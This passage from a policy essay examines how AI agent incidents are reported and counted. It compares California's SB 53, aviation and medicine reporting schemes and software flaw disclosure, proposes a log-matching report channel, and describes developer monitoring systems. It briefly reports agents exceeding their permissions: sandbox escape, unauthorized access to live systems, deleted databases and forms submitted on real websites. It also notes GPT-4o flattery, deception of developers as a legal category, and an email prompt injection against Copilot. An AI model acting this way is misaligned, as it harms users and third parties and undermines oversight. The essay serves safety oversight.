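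In California, SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review lists the main types:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
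- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls

The last type doesn't require an injury, but the deception has to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and can't come from a test designed to provoke it. By comparison, a robotaxi operator may have to report a crash that causes just over $1,000 in damage.

A California official said in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" under the state's AI law, according to Mission Local, which reported that the law didn't cover the wiki case either. The law didn't cover the break-in partly because it excludes safety evaluations, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

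Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal's scope is much narrower than that of NHTSA's complaint form, which accepts any suspected vehicle defect. Neither the incident with Lemkin's database nor the one with Yue's inbox would have met the definition of a critical safety incident. The law, as published by CounselStack, requires the state to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public.

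California hasn't published any results yet. From January 2027, it will publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. Johnson (2025) points out that the public won't learn which models were involved, so users who had seen similar behaviour couldn't tell whether a report was about the model they use.

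### Who reports, and out of how many uses

| Record | Who reports | What triggers a report | What is verified | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, often with a news article | Alleged harm or near harm | That the sources support the entry | No |
| OECD monitor | News outlets | Actual or plausible harm | Relevance, by language models | No, only the amount of AI news |
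| METR catalogue | METR and developers | An agent clearly acting against the user's intention | Transcripts of METR's own tests, with less detail for many other cases | No |
| Open-web searches | Outside researchers | Text or usernames like those of known agents | Public traces, but often not who ran the agents | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | A serious incident | No findings published | Not published |
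| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | A critical safety incident | The state must review developers' reports | Not published |

Developers can supply the missing exposure figures, as Anthropic did when it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in. According to IST, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. That is about one run in 23,500. The earliest incident occurred in April, about three months before the review.

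The figure probably understates the risk for runs with internet access. The incidents happened because a misconfiguration had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, and runs without a connection couldn't have failed this way. If only 10,000 of the runs had been connected, for example, the rate among them would have been about one in 1,700.

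## Turning user reports into monitoring of deployed agents

Anthropic could count the failures in its evaluation runs because it started every run and kept the records. When customers use an agent, its developer may not learn of a failure until somebody complains. If the developer set up a reporting channel and compared the complaints with its logs, it could learn which failures users notice and how many they don't report.

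### What carries over from cars

Much of what investigators ask about cars has an equivalent for agents. The monthly mileage that NHTSA demanded from Tesla corresponds to a count of agent sessions, and the FSD version to the model version. Just as it mattered in Katy who controlled the speed and who controlled the steering, it matters which actions an agent could take by itself and which ones a person approved.

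A car that runs a red light often does so in front of witnesses, who can identify it by its number plate. When an agent puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, there is no event for bystanders to film, and a colleague who relies on the figure may not know that an agent produced it.

Developers can also change a model or its standing instructions without telling anyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A complaint that gives only the product's name is hard to connect to a change like that.

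The evidence about an agent is often in several places. Suppose an online shop's support agent cancels the wrong order:

| Party | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The text that the model received and wrote, and the model version |
| Operator (the shop) | The agent's permissions and the order system's records |
| User (the customer) | What they wanted, and an email saying their order is gone |

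The developer's log might show a perfectly reasonable command, because only the shop's records reveal that the order belonged to someone else.

A session is also a less consistent unit than a mile. One session may be a single question, while another runs overnight and executes thousands of commands. If people start giving agents longer jobs, failures per session will rise even if each command is as reliable as before.

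One big advantage of agents over cars is that investigators can replay a session hundreds of times in a copy of the original environment, which is hardly possible with a crash. They need the same model version to do this, so a developer that retires a version should keep a copy for them.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call that the airline discussed only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as foreshadowing the crash that killed all 92 people on board TWA Flight 514 that December. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), set up in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew warn the whole industry.

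The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, provides most of the money, but NASA runs the system. This separation matters because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA may not tell the FAA who filed a report, and the FAA won't fine or suspend someone who reported their own violation if:

- it was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
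- the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years
- they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

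NASA's aviation reporting system received 106,087 reports in 2023. Since 1976 it has issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but an alert is sometimes enough. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use.

NASA doesn't investigate most reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The agency advises against inferring trends from the reports, because many people who could file one don't. NASA also surveyed pilots about safety incidents, but a review concluded that the results shouldn't be used to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

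A reporting channel for agents couldn't copy all of this. Destroying the original report protects the pilot but makes it impossible to match the report to other records later, so for agents the matching would have to happen before the original is destroyed. The promise of immunity would also need to come from employers rather than a regulator, because someone whose agent wiped a live database is probably more afraid of their employer.

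### Suspected side effects of medicines

The UK's Yellow Card scheme dates from 1964. According to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, receives around 60,000 reports in an average year and has accepted them from patients and the public since 2005.

People can report a problem if they only suspect that a medicine caused it. MHRA's *Yellow Card*, a 2019 appeal for more reports, asks them to do so even if someone else may have already reported it, because the system can detect duplicates. The MHRA publishes the suspected reactions to each medicine about a month after receiving them, with guidance on how to avoid misreading the data.

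According to the appeal, people report 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others. A later note on the same page warns against applying these figures to COVID-19 vaccines, because the public was much more aware of the scheme by then.

According to the MHRA, reporting also tends to be highest in a medicine's first one or two years on the market and then falls. The regulator says the data can't give reaction rates or compare the safety of different medicines, partly because it has limited information about people who took a medicine without a reaction. Clip counts have both problems, and each new version of an agent may set off another burst of reports.

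In 2018, Yellow Card reports from community pharmacists fell by 14% and those from GPs by 4%. The MHRA treated this as a problem with reporting, not as a sign that medicines had become safer. A fall in posts about agents could likewise mean that users are reporting fewer of the failures they see.

### Disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately, so that attackers can't use it before there is a fix. They publish the details when the fix is ready or after a deadline, often 90 days. Serious flaws usually get a public number so that everyone can tell which flaw a report is about.

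This system already covers some agent failures. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices omit the details that would show how and why the agent complied. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the fix works.

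The approach works best for flaws that a company can reproduce on demand. If an agent wrongly deletes files in one session out of 50,000, a company that tries the user's instructions three times will probably see nothing wrong and close the case.

### Proposals for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, would extend this kind of disclosure to general-purpose AI. It has three parts:

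1. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules when testing.
2. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might concern, since a flaw in one company's model often affects others.

The third part would have helped with the 1974 near miss. But like the 2024 safe harbour proposal, this one is mainly for people who deliberately look for flaws.

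Ezell and colleagues focus on what investigators need after an agent has caused harm. They want reports to include the exact model version, the agent's tools and what those tools allowed it to do, and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete log for a limited time, or longer if someone needed to investigate.

The time limit on stored logs could be a problem. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for no storage at all. If a user takes six weeks to notice a missing folder, the log might already be gone. A report button could partly fix this by saving the log as soon as the user presses it.

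*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the whole sequence of steps that led to an incident, including how much the user had allowed the agent to do without asking. It lists efficient ways to collect this information and to detect incidents automatically as unsolved problems.

Developers can also look for failures that nobody reported, without having staff read everyone's conversations. They could start with their own employees' sessions, have a model flag suspicious ones, and ask someone who already has access to check those. Once the search works, they could run it on customers' sessions and show staff only summaries with the personal details removed. Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use its models, also hides topics that too few users share. This protects privacy, but a search with the same rule would miss a failure that affected only three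 people.

### What developers did in 2026

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user became more unhappy, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. The study included only users whose settings allowed this. In the conversations where users became more unhappy, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour.

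That makes unhappiness a useful clue, but a search that relied on it would miss many violations. If users became unhappy in 5% of conversations, and those conversations were twice as likely to contain a violation than the others, they would include only about 10% of all conversations with violations.

In one case, a user gave ChatGPT an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. Without asking what the user meant, ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows. The user ran it and complained that it had deleted everything. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without this complaint. A search for delete commands in an agent's logs would have missed it because the user ran the macro.

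OpenAI now also monitors some customers' agents. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent does something consequential, such as making destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work. Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model.

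Business customers can receive these alerts on their own servers, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. A shop could then check an alert against its order system, combining two of the three parts of the record.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organizations, take longer. The oldest of the six incidents disclosed that day was from the previous October, so deadlines would be an improvement. But the procedure starts with an employee, so a user or a wiki moderator would first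 have to get an employee's attention.

Anthropic has started publishing separate reports on unintended actions, in addition to its system cards and regular risk reports. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some cases in the report involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies but didn't name them, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means only the agencies can check Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal.

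### The parts of a reporting channel

These practices cover parts of what a channel would need. For an agent that deletes data, a complete version might look like this:

| Part | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Defined event | The agent deletes data without the user's permission, even if a backup exists |
| Automatic record | Model version, instructions, permissions, and every action with its time |
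| Exposure | All sessions, and those in which the agent could delete data |
| Near misses | Deletions that the user or a safeguard stopped just in time |
| Open intake | A form for anyone affected, with or without an account |
| Matching | The developer finds each reported session and searches for similar ones |
| Outside audit | Someone independent tests whether that search works |
| Protection | No bans, lawsuits or dismissals for honest reports |
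| Publication | Regular counts by version, including reports the developer rejected or couldn't match |

It is best to settle the definition before anyone looks at the cases, as with the Austin clips. Near misses should be counted separately. If a new confirmation step turns deletions into near misses, the step is working, but the agent is still trying to delete the wrong files.

Bystanders can't give a session number, so a report form should accept whatever details they have. The German wiki's moderator, for example, had only the edits, their times and some usernames. The developer can search its logs for the text of the edits. The form should also let people write "unknown". *The Agent Incident Registry* labels missing information this way so nobody mistakes a blank for a "no".

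### Forty posts and 600 deletions

Suppose that 40 users post in one quarter that an agent deleted their data. The developer finds all 40 deletions in its logs. It then searches the rest of the quarter's 30 million sessions and finds another 560, making 600 in total:

failure rate = 600 ÷ 30 million = 20 per million sessions

reporting probability = 40 ÷ 600 ≈ 7%

Next quarter, the developer might be tempted to skip the search and divide the number of posts by 7%. But the reporting probability can change even if users behave exactly as before. Say that users post 30% of permanent deletions and 2% of those they can undo, and that fewer deletions are permanent in the second quarter:

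| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletions | 100 | 50 |
| Reversible deletions | 500 | 550 |
| Posts about permanent deletions | 30 | 15 |
| Posts about reversible deletions | 10 | 11 |
| Total posts | 40 | 26 |
| Deletions estimated from the first quarter's reporting probability | 600 | 390 |
| Actual deletions | 600 | 600 |

The estimate falls by 35%, although the agent deleted data just as often.

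Users' behaviour can change too. If a famous case raised the reporting probability to 20%, 80 posts would mean 400 deletions, not the 1,200 estimated from the old probability. A new report button could instead reduce public posts, because users might complain only to the developer.

Even the first quarter's figures depend on the quality of the log search. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 560 extra cases and found that the user had wanted 30 of the deletions, the estimated total would be about 430, the rate 14 per million and the reporting probability 9%. If the search flagged only unwanted deletions but missed half of them, the total would be 1,200, the rate 40 per million and the reporting probability 3%.

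Finding all 40 posted cases doesn't rule out the second possibility, since users had noticed those. Reviewing random sessions wouldn't help much either, because at a rate of 20 per million sessions, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no deletions of this kind. Reviewing a sample of the sessions in which the agent ran a delete command would be more efficient.

The developer therefore has to repeat the search each quarter. New posts still help check the search, because a confirmed deletion that it missed may point to a group of others it also missed.

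### Privacy, cost, false reports and control of the logs

Agent logs can contain medical records, passwords and private email, and users who never filed a report haven't agreed to let anyone read theirs. The best approach is to limit who can read each log. A user who files a report can give permission to open that session. Software can search the other sessions for a deletion followed by an objection from the user, and reviewers can then read a redacted extract.

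For customers who don't allow storage, the software could count such events during the session and keep only the total. If they refuse that too, the developer has to leave their sessions out of the denominator. In the example, if the developer could search only 20 million of the 30 million sessions, the rate would be 30 per million instead of 20.

The cost seems manageable for a large developer. If agents ran a delete command in 1.5 million of the 30 million sessions, and a model could review each of those sessions for two cents, the review would cost $30,000 a quarter. If people then spent 10 minutes on each of 1,000 flagged cases, that would add about 170 hours of work. Small developers would find this harder, but they have fewer sessions to search.

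An open form will attract mistaken and invented reports, and AI models make it easy to write thousands of convincing ones. Matching reports to session logs removes most of these with little effort, because a made-up report won't correspond to a real session. Matching won't catch a user who staged a deletion, but the log should at least contain the user's instructions. Reports from bystanders are harder to filter. A sensible approach is to check a random sample of them and prioritize those with evidence outside the reporter's control, such as a wiki's edit history.

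Matching doesn't work when an agent like OpenClaw and its model both run on the user's own computer. No company has the log, so these cases would need the slower checks that any posted transcript needs.

The most serious objection is that the developer controls the evidence. It could search carelessly, classify an embarrassing case as user error, or say it can't find the session, as Tesla did with the crash data in the Benavides case. Signed receipts would help with missing sessions, because a user with one could prove that the session took place.

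An independent body could test the search by collecting the reports, as NASA does for pilots, and withholding some from the developer until the search was finished. If it withheld 20 of the 40 deletions and the search found all 20, the share of missed cases would be no more than about 15% by the rule of three. This limit applies only to deletions like those that users report, so the independent body could also plant deletions that users are less likely to notice in test accounts and check whether the search finds them.

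In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could also check how a developer matches user reports to its logs. However, they work at the developer's invitation, whereas NHTSA can go to court to get a carmaker's data.
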